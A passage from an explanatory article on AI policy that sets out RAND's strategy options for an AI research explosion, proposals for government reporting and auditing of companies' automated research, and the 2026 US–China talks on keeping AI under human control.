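| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
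| Denial | Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe |

RAND's version of deterrence would have the United States stop its own most advanced AI development as well as threaten that of other countries, which goes further than MAIM.

The right course depends partly on whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage. It also depends on how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether states can agree to restrain themselves, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's programme. Rising efficiency makes a programme harder to suppress, and would make a pact of restraint harder to verify, because each year a programme needs fewer chips to reach the same capability.

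To prepare for all these possibilities, RAND recommends that the government invest in AI safety and in tools that keep people in control, learn more about AI development at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying agreements, overhaul the national security agencies, and draw up emergency plans. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, puts even more weight on resilience. Its strategy is to concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race, without trying to win it or slow it.

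Clark, who works at Anthropic, thinks American policy is currently closest to acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Keeping options open takes time as well as money, because technology for checking an agreement may take years to develop and the agreement itself must be negotiated. If software began to improve tenfold a month, a government that had waited for clearer evidence might have lost some of its options.

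### Seeing inside automated research

Both RAND's strategy and any form of deterrence depend on governments knowing what is happening inside the companies. Chan and colleagues make this their first priority. They say existing reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which measurements companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and differ between companies.

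They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. To estimate whether an explosion is likely, officials would need to know how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers. They would also need evidence of how much training time, data and experimental compute limit progress. To notice that an explosion had begun, they would track AI's share of research contributions and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Companies would also report incidents involving their internal systems and explain how they supervise those systems.

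These figures would reveal much that satellite images can't. A report of a sudden jump in efficiency would alert the government even if the company had added no chips. But companies may have reasons to understate the figures, so Chan and colleagues also consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, offer precedents. Independent evaluators could also test a system before the company used it internally, since a check before public release might come months after the system had started improving its successors.

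Letting a company's own government see what it is doing doesn't reassure foreign rivals, and secret reports to Washington could even make Beijing more suspicious. Detailed reports that reached China might reveal the methods themselves. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence for a similar reason. A government could instead warn others, for example, that a company's efficiency had risen past an agreed rate, without explaining how. The others would still need some way to check the claim.

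Chan and colleagues recommend research into such checks, along with shared reporting of incidents and norms for disclosing early signs of an explosion. They also want governments to decide whether and how to deter another country from scaling up automated research, and to simulate an explosion in war games. Governments could work with data-centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down a whole site, which would give them an option between doing nothing and attacking. This would work only where the government had authority over the operator, or an agreement with the state that did.

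### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about these risks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that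 no written statement from the talks included this.

The publicly known terms don't limit automated research or let either side inspect the other's. A rule about military decisions wouldn't apply to a company improving its own software, even if the improvement later had military uses. The United States also tightened its chip controls in the same month, while the two countries were negotiating.

The incident channel could be useful sooner. If a cooling failure or a faulty update stopped a large training run, its owner might suspect sabotage, and officials could ask the other government about it before deciding to retaliate. They would then have to judge whether to believe the answer.
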